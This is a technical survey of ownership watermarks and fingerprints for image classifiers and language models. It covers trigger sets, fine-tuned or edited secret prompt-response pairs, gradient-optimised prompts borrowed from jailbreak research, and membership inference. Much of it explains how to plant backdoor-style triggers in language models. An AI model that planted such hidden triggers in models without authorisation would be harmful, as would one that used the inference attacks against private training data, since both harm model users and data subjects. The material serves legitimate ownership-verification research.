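DeepSigns marks the output layer after it has marked the hidden ones. Rouhani and colleagues choose their secret inputs, which they call keys, by where these fall inside the network:

1. The owner looks at the clouds of activations that her training data form and finds the thinly populated regions, where only the tails of the clouds reach.
2. She generates random images and passes each through the network. If few training examples have activations close to those of the random image, she keeps it and assigns it a random class. Otherwise she draws another. She collects 20 times as many keys as she needs, so 400 for a final set of 20.
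3. She fine-tunes the network on these keys mixed with some of the original training data, at a tenth of the original learning rate, until it labels more than 99% of the keys as assigned.
4. She discards every key that the marked network gets wrong or that the unmarked network already got right. From the rest she picks her 20 at random.

Rouhani and colleagues chose the empty regions to avoid false positives. An earlier method, frontier stitching, used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to lie near the border between two classes. Networks trained for the same task often draw similar borders, so an independent model may classify these inputs the same way. Rouhani and colleagues argue that the empty regions differ from one network to the next.

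With 20 keys, none of the three test networks lost accuracy. The mark is weaker than the one in the hidden layers, though. It survived pruning of at most 60% of the weights in the MNIST network and 35% in the CIFAR-10 networks.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose an unrelated model matches each of K keys with probability p. The probability that it matches at least m of them is

P(m or more) = Σ (K choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from m to K

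With ten classes and randomly drawn labels, p is 0.1. For 20 keys this gives:

| Matches required | Mismatches allowed | Unrelated models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 14 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 13 | 0.24% |
| 8 | 12 | 0.04% |
| 9 | 11 | 0.006% |

Rouhani and colleagues accept a false-positive rate of at most one in a thousand. A threshold of seven matches out of 20 would wrongly flag about 24 in 10,000 unrelated models, and a threshold of eight would flag about four. The owner therefore needs eight matches, which is the paper's rule of fewer than 13 mismatches. A copy can lose more than half of its keys and still give her good evidence. She needs fewer matches when there are more classes, and with 100 classes four would be enough.

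This leeway matters when a thief overwrites the mark. Rouhani and colleagues ran their overwriting test on the output layer too, and report how many of the owner's keys the altered networks then missed on average:

| Network | Missed out of 20 (must be under 13) | Missed out of 30 (must be under 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 8.3 | 15.4 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 16.7 |
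| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 10.2 |

The attack destroyed over 40% of the 20-key mark in every network, but the rule still recognised all three. These figures are averages over several attacks, so a single attack may have pushed a copy past the limit. An unrelated model would miss 18 keys on average, and would miss nine or fewer less than once in a million tries. None of the six unmarked models queried passed the test, but six are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of four in 10,000, so the case against false positives rests on the calculation. Later independent studies have tried harder to remove trigger sets than their inventors did.

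### What the calculation assumes

If the owner draws her labels at random, each has a 0.1 chance of matching the suspect network's answer, however unevenly that network spreads its answers over the ten classes. Real classifiers do spread them unevenly. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10 million random inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-10, which put 99.6% of them in one class and none in five others. If an owner labelled all 20 of her noise images with that class, this unmarked network would match every label about 93% of the time.

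The last step of DeepSigns changes this calculation slightly. The owner discards keys that the unmarked network got right, which leaves nine possible labels for each image. An unrelated model that tends to predict differently from the unmarked network could then match each label with probability 1/9. The probability of eight or more matches out of 20 would be about 0.0008, which is still within the limit.

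As with a signature in the hidden layers, the owner must have fixed her keys before she saw the suspect model. Adi and colleagues therefore have her publish a commitment in advance, for example on a time-stamped public ledger. Nobody can read the keys from the commitment, and she can't change them later. A dishonest accuser may still be able to prepare images in advance that many innocent models will label the same way.

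Checking a watermark reveals its keys, and anyone who learns the keys can remove the watermark by retraining the network. Adi and colleagues therefore rely on a trusted judge who keeps the keys secret. Alternatively, the owner can plant several trigger sets and reveal one per check, though the network can hold only a limited number of sets without losing accuracy.

### What a one-bit mark can't do

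Rouhani and colleagues call their output-layer mark a 1-bit watermark, while other researchers call such marks zero-bit. Twenty noise images with random labels don't identify the owner, so she has to prove separately that they are hers. To trace a leak, she needs a different trigger set for each customer. *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers* (Masrani, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models by giving each customer's copy its own secret key, which makes the model produce nearly random words.

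ChainMarks ties the trigger set to its owner. The owner starts from a secret number and applies a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, to get the first trigger image. She hashes that image to get the next, and so on. For the labels, she writes her digital signature as a number in base C, where C is the number of classes, and uses its digits in order. A forger can adjust noise images until a model gives the labels he wants, but the adjusted images no longer form a chain. In the tests of Choi and colleagues, such forgeries succeeded against four older schemes, including that of Adi and colleagues, and failed against ChainMarks.

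However, their threshold is too lenient. They conclude that 14 matches out of 100 are enough on CIFAR-10, with a chance of less than one in 10 million that guessing would do as well. Their calculation assumes that the class the network predicts most often accounts for exactly ten of the 100 labels. If the signature's digits are effectively random, that class will account for 14 or more labels about 12% of the time, and an unmarked network that assigns nearly all noise to it would then pass. The ordinary binomial calculation requires 29 matches for the same level of confidence. Their marked CIFAR-10 networks still matched 67 of 100 labels on average after the attacks they tried, so most copies would also pass the stricter test.

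The other limitation is that a trigger set is a collection of deliberate mistakes. In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) object that a thief who discovers the backdoor could use it to force wrong answers. They measure the harm by accuracy on the ordinary test images and the trigger images together, counting only true labels as correct. With 1,024 trigger images, conventional backdoor marks score about ten points lower than their own method. Much of that gap comes from how they measure harm, since the backdoored network has learned to mislabel every trigger image. With 20 trigger images, the gap would almost vanish. The objection matters more where a single forced error could do damage.

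### A mark in the explanation

Shao and colleagues embed the watermark in the explanation for one prediction, without changing the model's predictions. They use feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. Their version hides parts of an image and records how the answer changes.

To read a mark of k bits, the owner takes one trigger image and divides it into k parts. She makes a series of copies with some parts blacked out, sends them to the suspect and notes the probability it gives to the image's correct class. She then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which parts were visible:

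W = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹ Mᵀv

Each row of M records which parts one copy showed (1) or hid (0), v lists the probabilities, and λ is a small number that keeps the fit stable. The result, W, has one weight for each part. A weight of zero or more gives the bit 1, and a negative weight gives 0.

Suppose the image has four parts, and the probability of the correct class is 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 when the owner hides the first, second, third and fourth part in turn. With λ set to zero, the weights are −0.03, 0.37, −0.03 and 0.57, so the bits are 0, 1, 0, 1. Hiding the second or fourth part lowers the probability of the correct class, while hiding either of the others barely changes it.

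To plant the mark, the owner fine-tunes her network with an extra penalty:

penalty = Σᵢ max(0, ε − Wᵢ bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the bit she wants, and ε is 0.01. The penalty reaches zero once every weight has the right sign and a size of at least ε. The trigger image keeps its correct label throughout.

Shao and colleagues embedded marks of 64, 256 and 1,024 bits in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. They read back at least 98.9% of the bits every time. Most networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, though in the worst 1,024-bit case accuracy fell from 76.38% to 72.84%. Unmarked networks matched between 39% and 66% of the bits, compared with about half expected by chance.

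Overwriting a 1,024-bit mark left 90% of it readable and lowered the stolen model's accuracy by more than six points. It also planted 82% of the thief's own mark, so both parties could produce evidence of ownership. The researchers propose registering marks with a timestamp and letting the earlier one prevail.

Their test accepts any match with a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a forger who tried 100 random trigger images could expect about one to pass. They put a forger's chance of success at 1 in 2ᵏ, but that is the chance of guessing all k bits correctly. The closest unmarked network nearly passed, with a p-value of 0.012. The owner can set a far stricter limit and still detect the marked networks, which had p-values of about 10⁻¹³ for 64 bits and 10⁻⁵⁴ for 256.

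Shao and colleagues call this a black-box method, but the main version needs the suspect network's output probabilities, which makes it grey-box. If the network returns only labels, each query shows only whether it still recognises the partly hidden image, so the owner needs many more queries to plant the mark and to read it. For a 256-bit mark in an ImageNet classifier, using 256 masked copies to plant the mark and the same number to read it recovered 57% of the bits, barely better than chance. Using 1,024 copies at each stage recovered 73%, and 4,096 recovered 95%. DeepSigns, by comparison, needs 20 queries. A service that receives thousands of masked copies of one image has a good chance of noticing.

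## Secret prompts for language models

An image classifier picks from a short list of labels, so the owner can check a trigger set by counting matches. A language model writes free text, so the owner first has to decide what counts as a match, since a copied model may add a greeting or change the wording.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, describe three rules for checking a model's answer to a secret prompt. The strictest accepts an answer only if it begins with the planted response. A looser rule accepts the response anywhere in the answer, and the loosest looks for a single keyword. If the planted response is "Without a doubt", the strictest rule rejects "Yes, without a doubt", while a keyword rule that looks for "doubt" also accepts "I doubt it". Looser rules find more copies but also wrongly flag more independent models as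 copies.

Even an exact copy doesn't always give the same answer. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. A planted one-word response with a probability of 0.6 appears every time at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, but only six times in ten at temperature 1. The owner can't control this setting because the service chooses it. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, found that existing methods that query the suspect and examine its text do worse as the temperature rises. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, add further variation.

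System prompts cause a similar problem, because a model told to talk like a pirate may not open with "Without a doubt". A useful fingerprint also has to survive ordinary fine-tuning, merging and quantisation.

### Planting a response by fine-tuning

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts the classifier backdoor to language models. A typical secret prompt begins 明葆使顺eee兹W山 and continues as a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The response to every secret prompt is ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog". The owner makes ten such prompts and mixes them with 50 ordinary instructions so that the model doesn't produce nonsense in response to other prompts. Fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on these 60 examples took under a minute on one graphics processor.

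When the researchers fine-tuned the first version of the marked models on between 15,000 and 73,000 new examples, as a customer might, most of the models gave only 32–44% of the planted responses. Planting the responses had also lowered the models' scores on standard tests. The researchers improved the method by putting the jumble inside an ordinary-looking chat, in which the user asks the assistant to decrypt a message. They also trained the model only on the response, not on the random characters before it, which are pure noise to the model. They then ran 12 tests with four models and three sets of new data. The models gave every planted response in 11 tests and 75% of them in the other. At temperature 0.7, the averages ranged from 87.5% to 100%.

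Another version scored 100% on all 51 fine-tuned models, but it is a white-box method. The owner takes the suspect's embedding table, combines it with the rest of her own published model and a small secret component, and checks whether the response appears.

The paper's rule requires the suspect model to give every planted response. The paper sets no false-positive rate for this rule, and ten matches are not ten separate pieces of evidence when every prompt has the same response. Independent models are unlikely to be falsely matched because they would hardly ever answer with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Marked models were more likely to give this response to the wrong prompts. After one round of fine-tuning, a marked Llama 2 gave it to 36% of prompts that merely resembled the secret ones.

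*CTCC* (2025) spreads its secret trigger over several turns of a conversation. Its marked models gave the watermark response in all 100 trigger conversations and in none of the ordinary ones. Unmarked models never gave it, though with 100 trials their true rate could still be 3%.

### Letting a hash choose the answer

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, give each prompt its own answer and let a cryptographic hash choose it:

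1. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure", "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, she hashes the question together with the full set of questions and the full list of answers.
3. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255. She plants the answer in that position on the list.

Suppose one question asks whether anyone has built a lighthouse on a moon of Saturn, and its hash ends in 181. The model's owner then trains the model to begin its reply with answer 181, which might be "Without a doubt". Changing one letter in any of the ten questions changes all ten hashes, so the owner can't assign the answers to suit a particular model.

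Russinovich and colleagues use the exact-start rule and require two correct answers out of ten. They assume an unmarked model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a planted answer, which makes the false-positive rate about 4.5 in 100,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure comes from measuring their four models before marking, and another model might open with "Sure" far more often. The hash provides a safer limit that doesn't depend on how a model usually opens its replies. Because the hash picks answers more or less at random, even a model that opened every reply with something from the list would have only a 1 in 256 chance of giving the planted answer to each question, assuming no answer on the list is the beginning of another. Such a model would pass about once in 1,500 tests.

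To keep the fingerprint working under system prompts, the researchers train the model on each question with many different system prompts that GPT-4 writes, and they add a few random tokens around the questions. Without the varied prompts in training, the fingerprint failed in every model under the pirate instruction and under another that restricted the model to discussing the weather. With them, questions made of random tokens kept over 99% of their strength (the probability that the model gives the planted answer), and natural questions kept 83% on average. The researchers also tested Instructional Fingerprinting on Llama 3 with system prompts. An instruction to be courteous cut the strength of its response to below 4%, and most of the other prompts cut it to almost nothing.

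For a 99% chance of two correct answers after fine-tuning on medical conversations, the owner of a chat version of Llama 3 would need one or two passes through natural questions and up to 25 through random ones. A base version needed at most six passes with random questions. With natural questions it usually needed fewer than 40, but one combination of fine-tuning and system prompt took 270. Storing the weights in 8 bits reduced the strength by less than 2.5 percentage points. Planting took about eight minutes for the base Llama 3 on eight graphics processors, but one run on the chat version took over ten hours.

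### Thousands of natural prompts

As with trigger sets, every check reveals some of the owner's secrets, so she needs many prompts. Pairing natural prompts with random answers is a poor way to get them, because training a model to end an ordinary sentence with an arbitrary word distorts the model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that the model's general performance suffered badly beyond 256 such pairs.

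Their own method plants answers that are unlikely but still sensible. For example, the prompt "Documentation is a crucial part of any project, and it's often overlooked until the" has a planted continuation that begins "final stages". To find such an answer, the owner lists the possible next tokens from most to least probable and goes down the list until the probabilities add up to 0.8. She then picks one of the next three tokens at random. The researchers call this Perinucleus sampling, because the group of likely tokens is called the nucleus, and the perinucleus of a cell is the region just outside its nucleus.

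Suppose the model gives "last" a probability of 0.5, "end" 0.2 and "very" 0.12. These three add up to 0.82 and form the nucleus. If the three next most likely tokens are "final", "deadline" and "project", the owner picks one of them. On average, the original model gave the chosen token a probability of 0.014.

Two precautions limit the damage to the model. After every training step, the owner replaces the weights with a mix of one-quarter new weights and three-quarters original weights. The owner also makes a quarter of the training data ordinary text generated by the model itself. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 without a significant loss on general tests. On Mistral and Gemma models, the loss was about 5%.

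The random choice among three tokens also limits false positives. Whatever an independent model tends to say, it can match each choice at most a third of the time. If the owner asks M prompts and requires m matches, then

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

With 200 prompts and 100 required matches, the limit is about 1 in 67,000. This overstates the chance of a false accusation, since most of the unmarked models that the researchers tried gave the planted tokens a probability below 0.1.

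A copy can lose many fingerprints and still pass such a test. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs in a model and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions, and 77% of the pairs survived. With 8,192 pairs, over 60% survived. Without the two precautions, 97% of the 1,024 pairs survived, but general performance was lower. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems erased fewer pairs than fine-tuning on Alpaca, probably because mathematics problems look less like the secret prompts.

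When the researchers merged the marked model in equal parts with the chat version of Llama 3.1, 61% of the fingerprints remained. An owner who sent 200 prompts to such a merged model would expect 122 matches and would fail to detect it less than once in a thousand tests. When the marked model made up only a fifth of the merge, about 11% of the fingerprints remained, which is too few for this rule.

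These figures assume that the program picks the most likely token. A higher temperature lowers the number of matches, and the owner can compensate by planting two acceptable answers per prompt. An unfamiliar system prompt cut recognition from 99% to 55%, and training with a set of system prompts restored it to 98.5%. Russinovich and colleagues used the same method, but recognition fell below 10% under instructions such as the pirate one. A setting in the published code raised it to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably on ordinary questions.

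### Writing an answer in, or taking one out

Model editing, the technique behind *EditMark*, relies on the feed-forward layers behaving somewhat like a lookup table. The first half of such a layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the key, and the second half turns the key into an output. To plant a response, the owner computes the key that her secret prompt produces and solves for a small change, Δ, that makes the layer produce the output she wants for it. She also needs ordinary text to pass through unchanged, so she restricts the change with a matrix P:

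(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

W holds the weights of the second half, and K₀ contains the keys of ordinary text. P removes every part of the change that would affect those keys.

FPEdit edits a model to plant pairs of prompts and responses in natural English. However, customers may type a plain English prompt by accident. *Construction-Driven Injection* cites an earlier result in which a natural trigger at the end of a sentence set off the response by accident roughly 60% of the time. Random characters avoid this problem, but a host can easily filter them out by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

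The paper's own prompts mix languages instead. One might be a Swedish sentence with some of its nouns in Thai and a suffix borrowed from Turkish. The average perplexity was 96, against 1,302 for random characters, and ordinary text in 12 languages never triggered a response. The owner plants 132 pairs and checks them with the exact-start rule. These are the shares that still worked in Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese open-weight model:

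| Change to the marked model | FPEdit | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 78% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 85% | 94% |
| 8-bit storage | 90% | 95% |
| 4-bit storage | 88% | 95% |
| Pruning 30% of the weights | 60% | 68% |
| Pruning 40% of the weights | 8% | 17% |

In a much smaller Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights, only 55% of the mixed-language pairs survived fine-tuning on general instructions. The paper also compares editing to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. LoRA appears to do far worse, but its results for the Qwen model and for a Llama model a third the size are identical to two decimal places in every column. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such matching results, so the comparison is unreliable.

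*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the model forget certain answers. GPT-4 writes 500 ordinary questions with specific answers, and the owner has her model answer each one three times. She keeps the 100 questions it answers most confidently, then trains it with LoRA to make those answers improbable. If her model always gave the same year for an obscure treaty, the marked version would no longer give it. To preserve the model's other abilities, she also trains it on 900 ordinary examples. Average accuracy on 18 tests fell from 64.0% to 63.1%.

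With grey-box access to a suspect model, the owner counts how many of the old answers have a probability below 0.001. With black-box access, she counts the answers that share essentially no wording with the old ones. This evidence is weaker than a planted response because a model can fail to give an answer for many reasons. A small model that never learned about the treaty would also seem to have forgotten it. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on unrelated models and report almost no false positives, but this seems to depend on the unrelated model. In their comparison, an unmarked Llama 3 gave the selected answers an average probability of 0.38, against 0.66 for the unmarked Qwen model. An owner who relies on this method needs to test it on weak models as well as good ones.

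The missing answers survived merging well. In the following test, Xu and colleagues merged a marked Mistral model with Mistral's chat version by adding up their weight changes in different proportions:

| Share of the marked model in the merge | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | ForgetMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
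| 30% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

All three marks were inserted with LoRA, which put the two older methods at a disadvantage. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* had already found that later fine-tuning erases pairs planted this way more easily. ForgetMark's main weakness is fine-tuning. After 1,000 further training steps on chat data, the model still failed to give 82–87% of the old answers, depending on the checking rule. After 20,000 steps, it had started giving most of them again and failed to give only 18–23%.

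### Prompts found in the unaltered model

An owner who planted nothing in her model before release can still search it for prompts that make it, and few other models, give a particular answer. ProFLingo, TRAP and RoFL do this with a technique from jailbreak research. The owner adds arbitrary tokens to a question, then uses the model's gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) to find replacements that make her chosen answer more likely. She repeats this until the model gives that answer. In TRAP, the question asks for a number, and the added tokens make the model reply with one the owner chose in secret, such as 314.

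The resulting prompts look like gibberish, and they fit the original model more closely than they fit its descendants. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, measured how closely by optimising a set of prompts on Llama 2 and trying it on models that others had derived from it. They then optimised a second set on Llama 2 and a pruned relative together, using two chat formats. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the chosen answer:

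| Model | Optimised on Llama 2 alone | Optimised on both models and two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 78% | 98% |
| Trained further on human feedback | 80% | 96% |
| Vicuna, a chat model | 14% | 56% |
| A Chinese-language version | 8% | 60% |
| CodeLlama, for programming | 0% | 12% |
| Llemma, for mathematics | 2% | 4% |
| Eight kinds of merge with a mathematics model | 18–58% | 52–94% |
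| 5% pruned, least important weights first | 14% | 72% |

The second set works much better, but CodeLlama and Llemma, which were trained much further, still mostly go undetected. As a control, the researchers optimised prompts on Llama 2 together with an unrelated model. Those prompts worked on almost no models, not even Llama 2, so the gain comes from what related models share. To get the prompts past perplexity filters, Wang and colleagues also place the added tokens in the cells of a table, where strange strings have lower perplexity.

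*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* avoids the question of wording by asking for one of four letters, A to D. The owner records how her model answers an ordinary multiple-choice question and picks a letter that it considers unlikely. She then optimises added tokens until the model chooses that letter. To measure how complete the change is, she uses the log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen letter:

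margin = min( L with the added tokens, −L without them )

If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.95, the two terms are 2.94 and 3.89, and the margin is the smaller one, 2.94. A minimum margin of 2 guarantees that the letter had a probability below 0.12 before and above 0.88 afterwards. The owner sends the finished prompts to the suspect and compares the share of matching letters with a threshold she fixed in advance. An unreadable answer counts as a miss.

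The paper compares methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. Its method averaged 0.986 over four model families, compared with 0.888 for ProFLingo and 0.793 for TRAP. The method separated derived from independent models perfectly in three families, so its AUC in the fourth must have been about 0.94.

Even with good separation, the owner needs to know how often a given threshold would lead her to accuse an innocent developer. Suppose she uses 100 prompts and requires 45 matches. An independent model that picked her letter a quarter of the time would pass about once in 90,000 tests. But the added tokens can push unrelated models towards the same letter, and according to the paper, strong optimisation makes this worse. If an independent model picked her letter 40% of the time, it would pass about 18% of tests. She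 therefore has to measure the rate on many independent models.

In Yang and colleagues' method, the owner sends the suspect ordinary questions and doesn't need any particular answer. She then computes the probability that her own model and several unrelated public models would have given to each word of the replies. A small neural network compares the patterns, and the suspect counts as a copy if its replies fit her model better than they fit the others. The method worked on three reasoning models, for which the TRAP search had failed to find usable prompts. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it detected 89–93% of the derived reasoning models. On Llama 3.1, an ordinary chat model, it detected 54%, compared with 74% for TRAP. A false-positive rate of 3% is far too high for an owner who checks hundreds of services.

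*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reseller serves the model it advertises. The test uses facts at the edge of what a model can recall, including wrong answers that the model gives every time. For 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

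Passing this test doesn't prove copying, because the test assumes the two models are the same and looks for evidence against that. In a four-model comparison, unrelated models also reproduced 44–79% of the borderline answers, so the owner would have to show that the suspect model reproduces them much more often than unrelated models do.

### A statistical bias in one subject area

A fingerprint can also be a bias spread over many ordinary answers. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Gloaguen and colleagues that builds such a fingerprint from a text watermark. At each step, the watermark favours a secret quarter of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens. The owner trains her model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, but only in French. Any French question then serves as a secret prompt, and the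 model gives an ordinary French answer with more green tokens than expected.

She checks the suspect by asking many French questions, pooling the answers and discarding repeated phrases so that she doesn't count the same evidence twice. With N green tokens among L, she computes

z = (N − 0.25 L) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × L)

If 33% of the tokens are green, an answer of 100 tokens gives z = 1.8, which an unmarked model would reach by chance about 3% of the time. With 1,000 tokens, z is 5.8 and the chance falls to about 3 in a billion. Because no answer has to match a particular text, changes in temperature and wording matter less than they do when testing for a planted response.

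The drawback is lower-quality French. Gloaguen and colleagues added 4 to the score of each green token before the model turned scores into probabilities, which multiplies a token's odds against the others by e⁴, or about 55. They reported little loss of quality. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1, accuracy on French benchmark questions fell only from 64% to 61%. But on open-ended French story writing, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and the average score from a language model judge fell from 7.8 to 3.7. Gloaguen and colleagues missed this partly because the figure they called perplexity was actually the average uncertainty over the next token.

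Adding 2 still more than doubled the perplexity. Adding 1 left a mark too weak to detect reliably once the researchers allowed for fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and changed sampling settings.

Hwang and colleagues bias the choice of next token only towards green tokens that score nearly as high as the likeliest one. If the likeliest token scores 9.0, the watermark may favour a green token at 8.7 but not one at 5.0, which would probably be a poor choice. A single text would then carry too little evidence for a normal text watermark, but an owner can ask a suspect model as many questions as she likes. She runs its answers through her original model to find where the scores were close, and counts green tokens only there. They report better French at the same detectability on several models.

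### What to plant before releasing weights

| Method | What the owner has to do | Evidence she collects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Fine-tune briefly on 60 examples | All 10 planted responses | Fails under many system prompts; prompts are easy to filter |
| Chain & Hash | Fine-tune with many system prompts, for minutes or hours | 2 of 10 answers with the right opening | Few prompts to spend |
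| Perinucleus | Fine-tune with ordinary text and weight averaging | For example, 100 of 200 first tokens | Some loss of quality; needs extra training for system prompts |
| Editing, with mixed-language prompts | Solve for small weight changes | Exact openings, up to 132 pairs | No general false-positive limit; weak in small models |
| ForgetMark | Suppress 100 known answers | Answers that are missing | Fine-tuning brings them back; weak models may also lack them |
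| Optimised prompts | Search her own model; no change to the weights | Share of chosen answers | Misses heavily retrained descendants |
| Multiple-choice prompts | The same search, with four possible answers | Share of chosen letters | Needs many independent models for comparison |
| French watermark | Train the model to imitate a biased version of itself | Green-token count over many answers | Worse French |

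An owner about to release a model's weights should first plant secret prompts and responses in the model. Perinucleus pairs are the best choice for most of them because the prompts look ordinary, she can plant a thousand or more, and she can calculate a limit on false positives without knowing anything about the suspect model. She should include varied system prompts and chat formats in the training, then check that the model still follows system prompts on normal questions. Adding ten Chain & Hash questions would give her a second test with its own calculated limit, if she confirms that the two sets don't interfere.

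Before release, the model's owner should fine-tune, merge, prune and quantise a few copies and run the test on each. This will show whether a threshold such as 100 matches out of 200 suits her model. She should also test independent models, especially ones trained for the same language or task. When she later checks a suspect model, she should use only some of her secret prompts and not reuse them.

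Searching for optimised prompts doesn't reduce the model's quality, and she can do it at any time, so it is a reasonable backup. The French watermark is worth considering if she can choose a subject area that few of her customers use. *EverTracer* (2025) is another option if she expects to have access to output probabilities. All the survival figures here are for ordinary modification, and a fingerprint is harder to detect when a host deliberately tries to hide it.

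## Using training data as evidence of copying

An owner whose model has no watermark, or whose watermark a thief has removed, may still be able to use her training data as evidence of copying. Networks behave slightly differently on examples they trained on than on other examples, and a copy can show the same difference. Membership inference tests for this difference one example at a time, while dataset inference combines the evidence from many examples.

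### One example at a time

Membership inference began as a privacy problem. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease.

The clue is the model's confidence. A classifier might give the right class a probability of 0.99 for a photograph it trained on and 0.85 for a similar one that is new to it. One number doesn't settle the matter, because some new photographs are easy. Shokri and colleagues therefore learn the difference from imitations of the target, called shadow models:

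1. The investigator gathers data like the target's training data and trains several shadow models on it, if possible with the same service or network design.
2. He queries each shadow model with its own training examples and labels the answers "in". He then queries it with examples it never saw and labels those answers "out".
3. He trains a classifier to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
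4. He queries the target with the example in question and gives the answer to this classifier.

They tested this on models that Google's machine-learning service had trained on 10,000 shoppers' purchase records. Each model sorted shoppers into types. Half of the records in the test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Types of shopper | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Records judged "in" that really were |
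|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The attack works when the model is much more accurate on its training data than on new data, which is called overfitting, and fails when the two accuracies are close. But overfitting isn't the only factor. One of Amazon's models for the same 100 types was 100% accurate on its training data and 50.4% accurate on new data, a wider gap than Google's, yet it leaked less.

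The attack also depends on seeing the model's probabilities. When a model trained on purchase records returned only its chosen label, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. The attack depends less on shadow models. Yeom and colleagues judged an example to be in the training data if the model's confidence was high enough, and *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found this nearly as accurate as the attack with shadow models.

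More training data weakens the signal, because each example has less influence on the weights. On CIFAR-10, 78% of the images that Shokri and colleagues judged "in" really were when the target had 2,500 training images, and 71% when it had 15,000. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, worked out how fast the signal fades. They used a stronger attack called LiRA, which trains some shadow models with the example in question and others without it. It fits a bell curve to the scores from each group and checks which curve the target's score fits better. The researchers fixed a low false-positive rate and measured how far the share of training examples caught exceeded it. In a simplified model of fine-tuning, this advantage shrinks roughly as

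true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≈ constant / √S

where S is the number of training examples per class. An advantage of 8 percentage points at 100 examples per class would fall to 0.8 points at 10,000. Image classifiers that the researchers fine-tuned from large pretrained networks followed a power law of the same form. The most exposed individual examples lost their signal more slowly, so a few unusual images may stay recognisable in a model that gives away almost nothing about the rest.

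### Why pooling helps

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses the owner's training data to test whether a suspect model was stolen. It assumes that every stolen copy contains information from that data, whether the thief took the weights, took the data or distilled the model through its query interface. Unlike an outsider, who has to guess which examples were in the training set, the owner knows them and can test the suspect on as many as she is willing to reveal.

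They show what this is worth with a classifier simple enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The first group is y times a fixed vector u, so it gives the label away. The second, x₂, is D random numbers with variance σ² that have nothing to do with the label. After one pass through m training examples, the classifier's weights are

w₁ = m u  and  w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ x₂ᵢ

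The random numbers of every training example are now part of w₂, which is a crude form of memorisation. The margin of an example measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. For this classifier it works out as

margin of a new example = c + crosstalk

margin of a training example ≈ c + crosstalk + Dσ²

The constant c is the same for all examples. The crosstalk comes from multiplying the example's random numbers by those of the other training examples. It averages zero, with a standard deviation of about √(mD) σ². The extra Dσ² comes from multiplying the example's random numbers by themselves.

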